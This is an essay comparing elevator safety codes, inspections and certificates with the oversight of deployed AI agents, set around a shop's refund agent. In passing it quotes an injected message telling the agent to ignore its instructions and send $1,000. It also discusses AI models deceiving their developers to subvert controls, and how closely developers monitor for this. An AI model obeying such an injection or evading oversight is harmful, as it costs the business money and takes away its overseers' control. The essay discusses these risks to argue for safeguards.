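# A consensus safety code with mandatory inspection for deployed AI: what elevator regulation offers and where the comparison fails

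## How a safety code, an inspection and a certificate work together

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private engineering society, publishes the main safety code for elevators in the United States. The code sets rules for building, testing, maintaining and altering elevators, and states and cities adopt it into law. Inspectors check each elevator against the code before the public rides it and at fixed intervals afterward. A public agency then issues a certificate that permits the elevator to operate and lapses unless the elevator passes inspection again.

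Elevators carry passengers on 18 billion trips a year, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Cars have licensed drivers and trains have trained crews, but elevator passengers only press a button and have no part in keeping the machine safe. The building owner is responsible for their safety but, as Elevator World's *Establishing an Elevator Compliance Organization* points out, generally lacks the expertise to judge the equipment. The owner therefore relies on a contractor, and an inspector is needed because contractors vary in quality.

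Similarly, businesses that use AI often run systems that another company built and that they cannot easily judge themselves. Whether the elevator arrangement could govern such systems depends on how it works in detail.

### Code, law and certificate

ASME's code, A17.1, reached its twenty-fourth edition in 2025 and is more than 500 pages long. It is a consensus standard, which means that a committee balanced among the interested groups approves it after a period of public comment. ASME cannot fine an owner or shut down a machine. The code gains legal force only when a state or city writes a particular edition into its own rules. The state, county or city agency in charge of elevators, called the enforcing authority, then applies the code and can add local requirements.

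The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *Conveyance Regulations* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, adopt the 2022 edition of A17.1 and expressly exclude later ones, so the 2025 edition has no statewide force in Colorado until the department amends its rule. The elevator industry wants states to move faster. Its model law, which Elevator World's *Consistent Safety for All Jurisdictions* summarizes, recommends adopting each edition within a year of publication.

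A government can also drop parts of what it adopts. The 2022 edition requires automatic elevators to have a monitor that stops them from running with a faulty door circuit. Colorado exempts elevators already in service unless the owner makes a substantial alteration or the state finds a material risk. But in Broward County, Florida, every existing elevator had to have the monitor by August 1, 2025, according to the county's guide for owners, *What You Need to Know* (Redmond, 2026).

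The certificate is much narrower than the code or the law. In Colorado, it records that one numbered elevator has had its required inspection and tests and that the owner has paid the fees. It is valid for about a year.

### One elevator, from permit to shutdown

Suppose the owner of a small office building in Colorado wants a passenger elevator. The maker designs it to the adopted edition of the code. The maker can follow prescriptive rules, which specify the materials, how to assemble them and how to inspect the result. If the design is unusual, the maker can instead use performance rules, which state only what the equipment must achieve. An accredited certification body then has to certify that the design is at least as safe as one that follows the prescriptive rules.

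The owner or installing contractor sends construction drawings, equipment specifications and a $300 permit fee to the state at least 30 days before work begins. State staff review the documents and either issue the permit or list what is missing. The contractor needs a license and must employ at least one licensed mechanic. The owner also registers the elevator for $200 and receives a number that stays on the control cabinet or main electrical switch.

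After installation, the elevator undergoes an acceptance inspection, in which the contractor's mechanic runs the tests while a licensed inspector watches. The inspector may be a public employee or someone the owner hires privately. A private inspector may not have an employment or subsidiary tie to the owner, the general contractor or the elevator contractor, and an inspector who consulted on the installation may not judge it afterwards. New inspectors generally need certification from a national association and a score of at least 90% on a state test of the regulations. The owner therefore often pays the inspector who checks the owner's elevator, and the safeguards against favoritism are the ban on ties, the license and the threat of losing it.

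An elevator needs a certificate as well as a passed inspection before it can operate. Under Colorado's *C.R.S. Section 9-5.5-113*, the elevator must pass its initial inspection, the inspector must find it safe and compliant, and the enforcing authority must then issue the certificate. In some states, this final approval also shifts responsibility from the installer to the owner. Under Washington's *RCW 70.87.060*, the installer is ordinarily responsible for operation, maintenance and tests until the state issues the operating permit, and the owner is responsible for safe operation and maintenance from then on.

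Every year after that, in the month when the certificate expires, the Colorado owner arranges a periodic inspection and sends the state the passing report with $30. The inspector applies the edition of the code that was in force when the contractor installed the elevator, or when someone last altered it. Owners therefore do not have to upgrade an elevator from 1995 to meet each new edition, but two elevators with valid certificates can provide quite different levels of protection.

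The mechanic does most of the hands-on testing. On a traction elevator, the kind that hangs from ropes, the mechanic runs one set of tests every year and a more demanding set every five years, which tests parts such as the brakes and the safety gear with a full load or an approved substitute. The inspector has to witness these tests only once every five years. In the other four years, the inspector examines the elevator and verifies that the mechanic did the annual test. The owner must keep a written maintenance program on site, with records going back five years.

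The consequence depends on the defect. If the emergency intercom is dead or the doors close too hard, the state may issue a temporary certificate, normally for 60 days, while the owner arranges the repair. The interlock keeps an elevator from moving unless the landing door is closed and locked. If it breaks, the elevator is shut down, and the regulations allow no grace period. In Broward County, an owner whose elevator fails the annual inspection has 90 days to correct the violations before the certificate can be issued.

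Then the owner changes something. The Colorado regulations sort changes by how much of the earlier inspection they undo:

- The owner can change a light bulb, or lay new flooring of the same material and weight, without telling anyone.
- Repair, and replacement of a part with one that is "basically the same as the original," do not count as alterations.
- A minor alteration, such as new buffers or a change to the speed governor (which detects a car moving too fast), needs a permit and a fresh inspection of the altered part only.
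- A major alteration, such as a higher rated speed or load, needs a complete acceptance inspection.
- A substantial alteration, such as installing a new controller, needs all of that, and the owner must also bring the elevator up to ASME's separate safety code for existing elevators.

The permit for any alteration costs $150, and the application is due 30 days ahead. The controller belongs in the last group because it governs when the car starts and stops and how fast it travels. A new controller can therefore change how the elevator behaves even when its steel has not changed.

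An inspector who finds imminent danger must immediately notify the enforcing authority and the owner and follow the state's procedure for shutting the elevator down. A mechanic who finds it reports to the contractor, who must do the same. The owner has 24 hours to report an accident that injures someone, and if a component malfunctioned or did not comply with the rules, the authority suspends or revokes the certificate. Nobody may restart an elevator after a shutdown without the authority's approval. An owner who ignores enforcement orders can be fined up to $1,000 per elevator per day.

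Other states divide the work differently. The Iowa Department of Inspections, Appeals, and Licensing charges $1,000 for a permit to install a traction elevator, and a state inspector must pass the equipment before anyone uses it. In South Carolina, the owner chooses and schedules the annual inspector, according to the state licensing department's page *Elevator Certificates of Operation or Construction Permits*. Every state now has some kind of program, though ten have no licensing standard for mechanics. In 2016, Elevator World floated the idea that elevator companies could employ the inspectors and issue the certificates themselves, since checking the newest equipment may take specialized knowledge. The owner bears most of the cost under all of these arrangements. Inspection results from New York City and Ontario give some idea of what this spending achieves.

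### What a deployed AI system consists of

An online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. An AI agent is software in which an AI model works toward a goal over several steps and uses other programs to do so. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses refunds as a running example and lists a model, tools and instructions as the three basic parts of an agent.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent's software passes the message to the model along with the shop's instructions, which include the refund policy. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The software runs the lookup and returns the result, and the model then outputs a request to refund $40. Before any money moves, a filter may reject the customer's message, or a rule may hold any refund above a set amount until an employee approves it. OpenAI illustrates the need for such checks outside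 the model with a message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and transfer $1,000 to the sender's account.

The model is only the trained network. The deployed system is the model as people use it, with its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. There is no settled term for the parts other than the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) calls the software and configuration around the model the "harness." Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses that word more narrowly, for instructions and guardrails, and counts tools and the surrounding environment separately. The companies that sell models agree that safety depends on more than the model. Anthropic warns that a well-trained model can still do damage through a badly configured harness or a tool with too much access.

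The longest parts list comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) adds memory, controls and logging, among other things. For the refund agent, the parts and the people who can change them after release look roughly like this:

| Part | In the refund agent | Who can change it after release |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network that reads messages and produces replies and tool requests | The developer trains new versions; the shop can switch to another model |
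| Instructions | The refund policy, the tone, when to involve an employee | The shop; the customer adds requests within a conversation |
| Tools and permissions | Order lookup, the refund function, the spending limit | The shop; an outside supplier can change the service behind a tool |
| Memory and data | Order records, earlier conversations, policy pages | The shop and its customers, simply by using the system |
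| Controls | Message filters, employee approval for large refunds | The shop, or the vendor whose platform it uses |
| Logs | The record of each step | The shop or its vendor |

These powers are unequal. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described a small set of hard rules that neither users nor businesses building on the model can override. Within those rules, the business has wide freedom. How much the user controls depends on the product. Anthropic lets users of its own apps choose which tools to switch on and whether each action runs freely, waits for approval or is blocked. A customer using a shop's AI assistant would ordinarily have no such settings and could only type messages.

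An update is any change to the deployed system after release, from a reworded instruction to a newly trained model. The business that runs the system does not make every update. In one case study collected by IMDA, the accounting firm PwC Singapore has an in-house team that watches for changes in the models behind its report-drafting agents, so that ordinary users do not have to deal with them.

IMDA also recommends grading changes by risk, much as elevator regulation does. A refined instruction may need only a light review, a new model or a change in the agent's autonomy may need a full one, and a critical change affecting high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment. But this is advice to companies on reviewing their own changes, with no permit or outside inspector involved. IMDA also cautions that small modifications to a complex system can have large effects, which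 makes it hard to know in advance which changes are minor.

The Colorado inspector who returns after a year expects to find the same machine, or a permit on file for any changes. But the shop can rewrite its AI's refund instructions in an afternoon, and the model's developer can release a new version the following week. Which steps, from permit to shutdown order, have a workable equivalent for AI, and which depend on the equipment staying the same between visits?

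## The safety brake and the 1921 survey of elevator deaths

Elevators had a working safety brake more than sixty years before the United States had a national elevator code. The brake protected against the accident people dreaded, in which the rope snapped and the car fell. But in 1921 two government engineers compiled records of elevator deaths and found that, in the largest sets of records, most victims had died at the landing door.

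### How the brake works

Elisha Otis, a factory engineer in Yonkers, New York, built freight hoists in the 1850s. These were open platforms that a rope pulled up between two posts, and if the rope broke, the platform fell with whoever stood on it. Otis used the rope's own pull to hold a brake open. Scientific American's *Hold the Elevator* (2013) retells the magazine's 1854 description of the mechanism, and the 1861 patent, which Google Patents reproduces as *Improvement in hoisting apparatus*, adds the details of the springs and teeth. The brake works like this:

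1. Each post has a rack, a vertical strip of teeth, on its inner side. The platform carries two pawls, which are pivoting catches that fit between the teeth.
2. The rope pulls on a vertical rod above the platform, and the rod pulls on two bent levers. As long as the rope carries the load, the levers hold the pawls clear of the racks.
3. When the rope breaks, the pull disappears. Springs move the rod and levers the other way and throw the pawls into the teeth.
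4. The teeth point upward like hooks, so the weight of the loaded platform locks the pawls in place. It also draws the two posts together, where straight teeth might have pushed them apart.

The brake is fail-safe, meaning that a failure leaves the equipment in a safe state. The rope holds the brake off during normal operation, so the brake engages if the rope breaks. Nobody has to notice the break or reach a lever in time. An AI refund agent would be fail-safe in the same way if a crash in its message filter blocked all refunds instead of letting them through.

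However, a device that is fail-safe against one failure can be useless against another. Albert Betteley, a Boston engineer, described two such cases in an 1859 patent that the historian Lee Gray quotes in Elevator World's *Elisha Otis at Crystal Palace, Part 2*. In the first, some part of the machinery beyond the rope gives way. In the second, the rope breaks but drags with enough friction to keep the pawls out of the racks until the car is moving fast, and the impact destroys both racks and pawls. Betteley was patenting a rival device, an air cushion, so he had a motive to find fault. Still, the second case points to a real limit, because Otis's brake responded to a slack rope and a platform can fall while its rope is still under some tension.

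Faster elevators needed a different brake, because a car descending at several hundred feet a minute cannot stop abruptly without injuring the people inside. In 1878 Otis's son Charles invented a brake, triggered by a speed governor, that slows the car gradually. Most elevators from then on had this device or something similar, according to American Heritage's *All Safe, Gentlemen, All Safe!* (2025).

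### What the public saw in 1854

Otis demonstrated the brake at the Crystal Palace, an exhibition hall in New York, by riding the platform up and having the rope cut. Accounts disagree about the year. The Library of Congress tells the story on a page headed September 20, 1853, and ASME's *Heavy Lifting* dates the invention to 1853. The confusion probably arose because the exhibition opened in July 1853 and Otis made his first sale that year.

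The demonstration took place in 1854. In Elevator World's *Elisha Otis' "Improved Elevator"*, Gray cites Otis's account book, which records $100 for a model hoist sent to the Crystal Palace on May 5. The *New York Tribune* described the rope-cutting on May 30. Gray found no evidence that Otis shouted "All safe, gentlemen," or that the showman P. T. Barnum paid for the exhibit, though both details appear in many retellings. George Prior, a British inventor, had designed a catch very similar to Otis's for mines in 1807, and the US Patent Office cited it against Otis's application in 1860.

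The demonstration showed that the brake could hold a slow platform, with its inventor aboard, after the rope was cut cleanly. It did not show how the brake would perform after years of wear, or how many people broken ropes killed in ordinary service. In an 1859 advertisement, Otis claimed that over four years broken ropes had killed ten men in New York City on other makers' hoists and none on the 118 elevators Otis had sold. These figures came from a seller and did not include the number of rival hoists in use, so they cannot show whose hoists were safer.

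People did have reason to fear broken ropes. Elevator World's *The Other Otis Legend* cites figures from 1848 that attribute 89 of 415 deaths, about one in five, in mines in Wales and several English counties to failed ropes and chains.

### Counting the deaths

Sixty years later, public attention to elevator safety still focused mainly on falling cars. In 1913, when the Woolworth Building, the world's tallest office building, was nearly finished, its promoters let a test car fall down the shaft with a glass of water inside. They reported that no water spilled.

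No national agency was counting elevator accidents at the time. The federal Bureau of Standards had meanwhile joined ASME in drafting a national code, and the drafters argued most about how to protect the doors to the shaft. Two of the bureau's engineers set out to settle the question with data. Oakes and Dickinson (1921), in *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks*, combined a field survey of door devices, carried out in 1918 and 1919, with accident records from three kinds of source:

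- **Newspapers.** Clipping bureaus, firms that cut out articles on a chosen subject for their clients, supplied reports of 978 deaths across the country between January 1913 and July 1918.
- **State agencies.** These recorded accidents to workers and left out the general public.
- **Cities.** The most useful municipal records came from coroners in Manhattan and in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago.

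The main counts of deaths were as follows:

| Records | Deaths | Fell down the shaft | Crushed between the car and the landing or shaft | All other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan coroner, 1907–1918 | 721 | 292 | 335 | 94, including falling cars |
| Cook County coroner, 1904–March 1916 | 401 | 169 | 152 | 80, of which falling elevators 24 |
| New York State industry, June 1914–June 1915 | 47 | 16 | 13 | 18, of which falling cars 3 |
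| Massachusetts industry, July 1913–June 1917 | 67 | 22 | 26 | 19, of which falling cars 3 |

In Manhattan, 87% of the deaths were in the two door-related groups. In Cook County, falling cars caused 6% of deaths, and falls into the shaft caused seven times as many. The categories do not match perfectly. Massachusetts, for example, put everyone caught between car and shaft in one group, whether or not it happened at a door. But falling cars caused a small share of deaths wherever the records list them separately.

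Most elevators had carried some form of safety brake for decades when the 24 deaths in Cook County occurred. The number could have been far higher without brakes, but nobody collected the data that would show by how much, so these figures do not measure how many lives the brake had saved. They are relevant to the narrower question of which hazard deserved attention next.

According to the body of the paper, well-designed interlocks might prevent 73.8% of deaths among the public, in places such as hotels, offices and apartment houses. The abstract mistakenly applies that percentage, the paper's best-known number, to all fatal accidents. For industrial employees the figure is 54%, and based on the newspaper reports alone, it is about 50%.

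The 73.8% also seems to come from the newspaper clippings alone. It is the sum of 36.9% for falls and 36.9% for crushing, which are exactly the shares in the clippings, where each cause killed 150 of the 407 people who died in public buildings. Gray, in Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics*, calls the clipping method thorough but "decidedly unscientific." Editors presumably favored dramatic accidents, and a falling car is more dramatic than a misstep at a door, so the bias may well have worked against the paper's conclusion. The coroners, who did not select deaths for their news value, recorded an even larger share at the doors.

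A count by cause also depends on who assigns the cause. In 1906 Frank Parkhurst was waiting for an elevator on the seventh floor of Chicago's Reliance Building. The coroner's entry, which Gray reprints in Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920* (2019), reads in part: "Deceased attempted to board elevator before gates closed." According to a newspaper, Parkhurst saw the automatic doors standing half open, stepped forward and fell about ten feet onto the roof of a car at the floor below. The coroner's wording suggests that Parkhurst was hasty, but the newspaper's account suggests that the door should have been locked. Gray found that investigators of the period often attributed accidents to carelessness, which identifies nothing an engineer could fix.

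Elevator builders knew before the survey that people died at doors. Philadelphia already required interlocks on passenger elevators, and some New York owners had installed them though no law required it. But single accidents, however well known, could not show the proportion of deaths from each cause. Falling cars and unlocked doors both looked like serious dangers, and the case for spending money on thousands of door locks depended on knowing that doors killed many times more people than falling cars did.

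### Why the remedy was an interlock

People fell down shafts largely because ordinary door latches did not hold. The bureau's staff checked several hundred doors and found 30% of the latches out of order. Parts had worn or come loose, and some doors bounced back open before the latch could catch.

One remedy on the market was an electric contact, a switch that keeps the car from moving while the door beside it is open. It protects someone halfway through the door from being crushed, but it doesn't prevent falls into the shaft, because only the old latch keeps the door shut once the car has left. An interlock prevents both kinds of accident because it also keeps the door locked while the car is elsewhere.

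Oakes and Dickinson also proposed rules for how these devices should fail. An interlock should still work without lubrication, and should not rely on stretched springs or on a single electrical circuit. A broken contact should keep the elevator from starting, which applies Otis's principle to the door instead of the rope. The committee writing ASME's 1921 code had provisionally adopted essentially the same rules.

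The best evidence that interlocks worked came from Philadelphia, which required them on passenger elevators but not on freight elevators. Elevators killed 23 people there in 1918. Four of the deaths involved passenger elevators, and only one of those four people was a passenger. The paper calls the result remarkable, but the comparison covers a single year and gives no number of trips, and freight elevators were more dangerous for other reasons, including open platforms and half-height gates. Still, fewer deaths on passenger elevators is what one would expect if interlocks prevented deaths.

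The 73.8% is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it counts the deaths that a working interlock could have addressed, and the same survey found many interlocks out of order. A repair can still defeat an interlock. In an accident that the workplace safety agency OSHA describes, someone had reattached a wire to the wrong terminal, which bypassed the door interlocks. The elevator ran for about 25 hours with no reported malfunction, then rose while a man was stepping in and killed him. The door-circuit monitor that the 2022 edition of A17.1 requires guards against this kind of fault.

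### What counts exist for AI

For AI, the closest thing to the coroners' records is a set of new reporting duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires companies that train the most capable general-purpose models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the section of the law that CounselStack reproduces, the reporting form covers the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports through the office's portal.

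California's AI safety law defines an incident narrowly. The definition includes loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and deceptive behavior that subverts the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk, according to the National Law Review. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Serious events can fall outside such a definition. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI. The duty to report also falls on the model's developer, so a shop whose refund agent pays out thousands of dollars by mistake would not have to report it.

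Very little of this reaches the public. Nobody can obtain the reports through a records request (CalMatters, 2025), though officials may pass them to the legislature and the governor, possibly with redactions. Starting January 1, 2027, the law requires an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information. Confidentiality has a reasonable purpose, since an incident report may describe a weakness that an attacker could use, and companies may be more candid in private. But it prevents outsiders from sorting the cases again by cause, as Oakes and Dickinson did. By late 2026, the public had learned about incidents mostly from journalists and the companies. In September, for instance, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behavior, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

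Other schemes leave similar gaps. New York's RAISE Act gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act does not require the individual reports to be published.

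Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, cover many more kinds of system. Like the clipping-bureau method, they draw mainly on news coverage, so they tend to miss harms that rarely make the news, such as a wrongly refused refund. They also have no equivalent of a coroner's file to be checked against.

None of these sources can give a rate per use, because none records the number of uses. Suppose two shops each report three wrongful refunds, but one shop's agent handled a thousand conversations and the other's handled a million. The first agent's error rate is a thousand times higher, yet the reports look identical. Likewise, whether six is a large number of OpenAI reports depends on the number of trials, which the reports don't include.

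Even with the data, someone would have to decide what counts as a "use". An elevator trip is easy to recognize, but a single request to an AI agent can lead to one step or several hundred. The businesses that run agents, and their vendors, often have logs they could use to count conversations, tasks or actions, but the incident laws do not require them to report those totals.

AI's lack of a nearly complete list of deaths, with a cause for each, may be a more urgent gap than the missing rate. The 1921 paper had no rate per trip either, but it could rank causes because it had such a list. Manhattan's building department published the number of passenger elevators in service each year from 1911, which would allow a rate per elevator, but the ranking did not depend on it. California's short plain description need not identify whether the model, its instructions, a tool, a permission or a filter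 failed, and an aggregated summary may remove whatever detail the description had. The developer also writes the report, and it has more at stake in how the cause is described than a coroner does.

### Catastrophes and near misses

A serious objection to relying on accident counts at all is that the first AI failure counted might kill thousands of people, which is too much harm to accept in exchange for data. Oakes and Dickinson could learn from accidents because elevators killed people one or two at a time, about sixty a year in Manhattan. Society could withstand each accident, study it and improve the locks.

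A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence about how likely they are. If the annual chance of a catastrophe is a constant *p* and years are independent, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%. So ten uneventful years would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only annual risks higher than about one in four. Constant risk is a generous assumption for AI, since developers keep replacing the models with more capable ones.

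The usual reply is to count precursors, the events that could have led to disaster if another safeguard had failed. California's law already does some of this, since deception that subverts a developer's controls can qualify as an incident even if nobody gets hurt. The bureau's latch survey also counted precursors. A loose latch can lead to a fall, and the staff could count hundreds of latches without waiting for a death. Precursors are also far more common than catastrophes, so they can reveal a weak safeguard early.

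I find no way around the remaining difficulty.

The bureau could check that bad latches mattered because coroners recorded the resulting falls. Nobody can yet make that check for an AI catastrophe, so it is uncertain which precursors would lead to one, and how often. The counts also depend on how closely developers monitor their models. A developer that monitors closely will find and report more deception than one that barely looks, and neither will report deception that succeeds. Precursor counts can therefore help developers find and repair weak safeguards, but they cannot be used to estimate the probability of a disaster.

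## How the elevator code was written, adopted and revised

When Oakes and Dickinson published their survey of elevator deaths in 1921, several cities and at least one state already had elevator rules. San Francisco, Boston and New York City issued theirs between 1911 and 1914. Manufacturers, insurers and the federal Bureau of Standards helped draft the rules. But according to ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights* (2021), the drafters relied mainly on field experience, anecdotes and accident reports, and the rules were inconsistent from city to city.

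### California's safety orders

In 1915 California's Industrial Accident Commission set up two subcommittees to write elevator rules, one in San Francisco and one in Los Angeles. The historian Lee Gray lists their members in Elevator World's *California's Elevator Safety Orders, 1915-1918*. The members came from building owners' associations, the elevator constructors' union, insurance companies, Otis and several iron works, and included an elevator inspector and a building inspector. The county coroner, Thomas Leland, was the first chair of the San Francisco group, followed by a building manager. Otis employees chaired the Los Angeles group throughout.

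The subcommittees published 37 tentative orders in early 1916 and heard criticism at a public hearing in each city. The order on limit switches, which stop a car that travels too far, shrank from eight paragraphs to three. The order on ropes grew because a witness in San Francisco had presented evidence that a badly fastened rope had killed someone, and nobody had conclusive data on how to fasten ropes.

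The commission therefore hired a testing firm to pull fastened ropes until they broke. The usual fastening methods were all safe if the worker chose the right socket, cleaned the wires and heated the metal properly. But none of the ropes reached the strength listed in its maker's catalog, apparently because the fastenings weakened them. Designers had been calculating their safety margins from the catalog figures, so the real margins were smaller than they believed. The subcommittees advised designers to allow larger margins.

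The orders took effect on October 1, 1916. In 1917 a state law required periodic inspections and operating permits for elevators in workplaces, and made it a crime to run one without a permit. A revised edition of the orders came out in April 1918, after another round of hearings, and remained in use until 1925. California had written rules, inspections and permits before the country had a national code.

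### The national code of 1921

The elevator manufacturers' association had written its own code in 1917, but ASME gave the job of writing a safety code to its Committee on the Protection of Industrial Workers. No member of that committee had a direct connection with the elevator industry, as Gray shows in Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 1*. The chair managed the switchboard department at General Electric.

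The committee still needed people who knew elevators. Of the 55 outsiders it credited with helping, 24 came from elevator companies or their suppliers. Gray puts the industry's share of the authors at 37%, apparently by counting the committee's own members too.

The new committee for the 1925 edition had seats for 24 organizations. The elevator industry's share of members fell to 24% (nine of 37), and those members represented six companies, down from 15 in 1921. The 1931 committee kept the same allocation of seats and had only three new members.

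### How the committee works today

The main committee is still small. The August 2022 roster in ASME's *Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators* (2023) lists 29 members, not counting a nonvoting secretary and a delegate from a Shanghai institute. Five of the 29 work for Otis, KONE or TK Elevator, three of the largest elevator companies. Regulators from California, Ohio and Ontario hold four seats, and the US Navy holds one. Many of the others are consultants or work for companies that make parts such as doors and controllers. More than twenty specialist committees, on subjects from earthquakes to hydraulics, do much of the drafting.

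No one on the main roster represents a building owners' association, as some of the Californians did in 1915, or a passenger group. Consultants often work for building owners, so owners have some indirect representation, but passengers depend on regulators to look after their interests.

ASME's (2015) procedures classify code committee members by the business interest of whoever supports their participation. On a safety committee, no category may hold more than one third of the seats unless the other categories and a supervisory board approve the exception on the record. ANSI (2021) gives this one-third limit as the historical test of balance for safety standards in general.

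At least two thirds of the members, excluding any who declare a conflict of interest, must approve a change to the code, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. With 29 members, a single category can hold at most nine seats, and a change needs 20 votes. If the makers held nine seats, they could not pass a rule alone, but they could block one if at least one other member opposed it or was absent.

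A proposal goes through these steps:

1. A project team drafts the change and circulates it for comment.
2. The members vote. Anyone who votes against has to explain why in writing and should propose an alternative. A vote against without a relevant explanation drops out of the count.
3. The team answers the objections. If some remain unresolved, or if the team makes a technical change, the committee votes again with the objections and answers in front of it.
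4. The public can comment, either during the voting or afterward. The team has to answer each relevant objection in writing, and the committee's members can change their votes in response.
5. A supervisory board confirms that the committee followed the procedure, and ANSI then approves the text as a national standard.

Anyone can appeal, first to the committee and then to the board. A further appeal, on procedural grounds only, goes to a separate panel that can decline to hear it. An objector is entitled to an answer, but a two-thirds majority can proceed despite the objection.

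Joining a committee costs nothing, according to ASME's *Safety Codes and Standards*, and the public may attend meetings and speak. The main obstacle is time. Gray recounts in Elevator World's *The A17.1 Centennial* that George Reppert served on code committees from 1925 to 1971 and took part in 12 of the 16 subcommittees that wrote the 1955 edition. A manufacturer can pay an employee to do that work for decades, which few tenants' groups could afford. A committee writing a code for AI agents would have the same difficulty. Model developers could easily send staff, but a shop that runs one refund agent probably couldn't, and its customers would have nobody to send.

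### From a committee vote to a state's law

A new edition of the code now appears every three years. The 2022 edition received final approval on December 19, 2022, and was published in September 2023. ASME made it effective in March 2024, but it became legally binding in Colorado only in January 2026, three years after its approval.

Colorado is not among the slowest states. *An Industry Evolving and United*, by Brinkman and Grone, reports that by August 2023, 35 states had adopted either the latest edition or the one before it, which left about fifteen further behind. That count treated the 2019 edition as the latest, but the 2022 edition came out the following month, so later counts had to be measured against it. Brinkman and Grone expected 35 states, though not the same ones, to be on the 2019 or 2022 edition by late 2025. Both work for the National Elevator Industry, Inc., a trade association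 whose members would save money if every state had the same rules, so they have a reason to emphasize the delays. But their counts of adopted editions are easy to check against state regulations.

Brinkman and Grone also complain that some states carry local deviations from one edition to the next without a safety assessment to justify them.

Some of this variety is deliberate. ASME explains in the preface that the code does not specify who is responsible for compliance, how often inspections should happen, or who may carry them out. Each government decides these matters, though an appendix recommends inspection intervals. The committee writes the technical rules because it has the expertise, while bodies accountable to voters decide on duties and penalties.

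For urgent matters, the committee can issue a "case," an approved alternative or early rule that people can use before the next edition. A case can also let users try a requirement before the committee writes it into the code. However, ASME warns that not every authority accepts cases automatically.

### Elevators that predate the rule

The 1921 code made no distinction between new elevators and those already in service. The 1925 edition gave the rules key numbers to show how each should apply to existing elevators, as Gray describes in Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 3*:

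- **0:** apply the rule immediately.
- **1:** do not apply it to existing elevators.
- **2:** apply it only as far as the enforcing authority orders.
- **3:** apply it when the owner next renews the ropes or other affected parts.
- **6, 12 or 24:** apply it that many months after the code's adoption.

The drafters thought it impractical to make any of the rules retroactive in older cities, where most elevators were old. Cities in the Middle and Far West had newer elevators and could apply much more of the code retroactively without hardship to owners.

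The committee dropped the key numbers in 1937 and left the decision to lawmakers. ASME's *Safety Code for Existing Elevators and Escalators* (2024) reprints the committee's reasoning that rebuilding an old installation to remove a minor hazard could cost an amount "entirely out of proportion to the benefits secured." The committee made exceptions for the worst hazards, recommending adequate safety brakes and door interlocks for every existing elevator. The interlocks were the remedy for the deaths at landing doors that coroners had recorded.

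States and cities then wrote their own rules for old elevators, and by the 1980s there were so many of these rules that the committee produced a national version, a separate code called A17.3, first published in 1986. It sets minimum requirements for elevators that do not conform to the 2000 or a later edition of A17.1, and owners must upgrade any that do not meet them. Stricter rules that already applied to an elevator continue to apply.

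ASME recommends that governments hold a public hearing before adopting A17.3 and appoint a local committee of owners, makers, insurers, unions and officials to decide how much time owners should get to comply with each provision. The code grows over time, and according to ANSI, the 2020 edition added protection against cars that rise too fast or move when they should not.

### Alterations and software

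An elevator of any age has to meet the current edition's rules on security, maintenance and alterations if the state has adopted them. The alteration rules take up 28 pages of the 2022 edition.

Under the code, alterations include some changes in behavior as well as new hardware such as a controller. Examples are a change in the type of motion control, which governs how the car accelerates, runs and stops, and a change in the type of operation control, which governs how the car responds to calls. On that reading, new software that turned two independent elevators into a coordinated pair would be an alteration even if the cabinet and motor stayed the same.

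The committee added rules for software as elevators came to depend on it. The 2007 edition covered programmable electronics that perform safety functions. The 2019 edition added requirements for executable software, and the 2022 edition added requirements for cybersecurity and remote operation.

The hard case is a software patch that keeps the same type of control but contains a mistake. An inspector would see nothing new, and the elevator might run normally until some rare combination of events exposed the mistake. The interlock and the safety brake limit this problem because they can stop the car whatever the controller commands. An AI agent has fewer such safeguards, and most changes to it are in software or text. A list of alterations for AI would therefore have to include changes that look trivial, since even a modest update can change how a model treats its users, as OpenAI found with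 ChatGPT in April 2025.

### Fast elevators in the Empire State Building

In the late 1920s the architects of the Empire State Building wanted elevators that could travel at up to 1,200 feet per minute. New York City's 1911 building code limited elevators to 700 feet per minute, about eight miles an hour, because a human operator in the car had to stop it level with the floor. The limit was still law, even though the new elevators had automatic controls that removed the reason for it.

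City officials and the national code committee, which shared several members, favored a higher limit. But the city could not finish revising its code before late 1931, and the building was due to open on May 1 of that year. ASME describes the solution:

1. Otis built and installed elevators that were capable of the higher speed.
2. Otis set the controls so that no car exceeded 700 feet per minute, and the building opened in compliance with the old code.
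3. Once the city had revised its code, Otis could readjust the controls of 54 elevators.
4. The city would then inspect those elevators at the higher speed.

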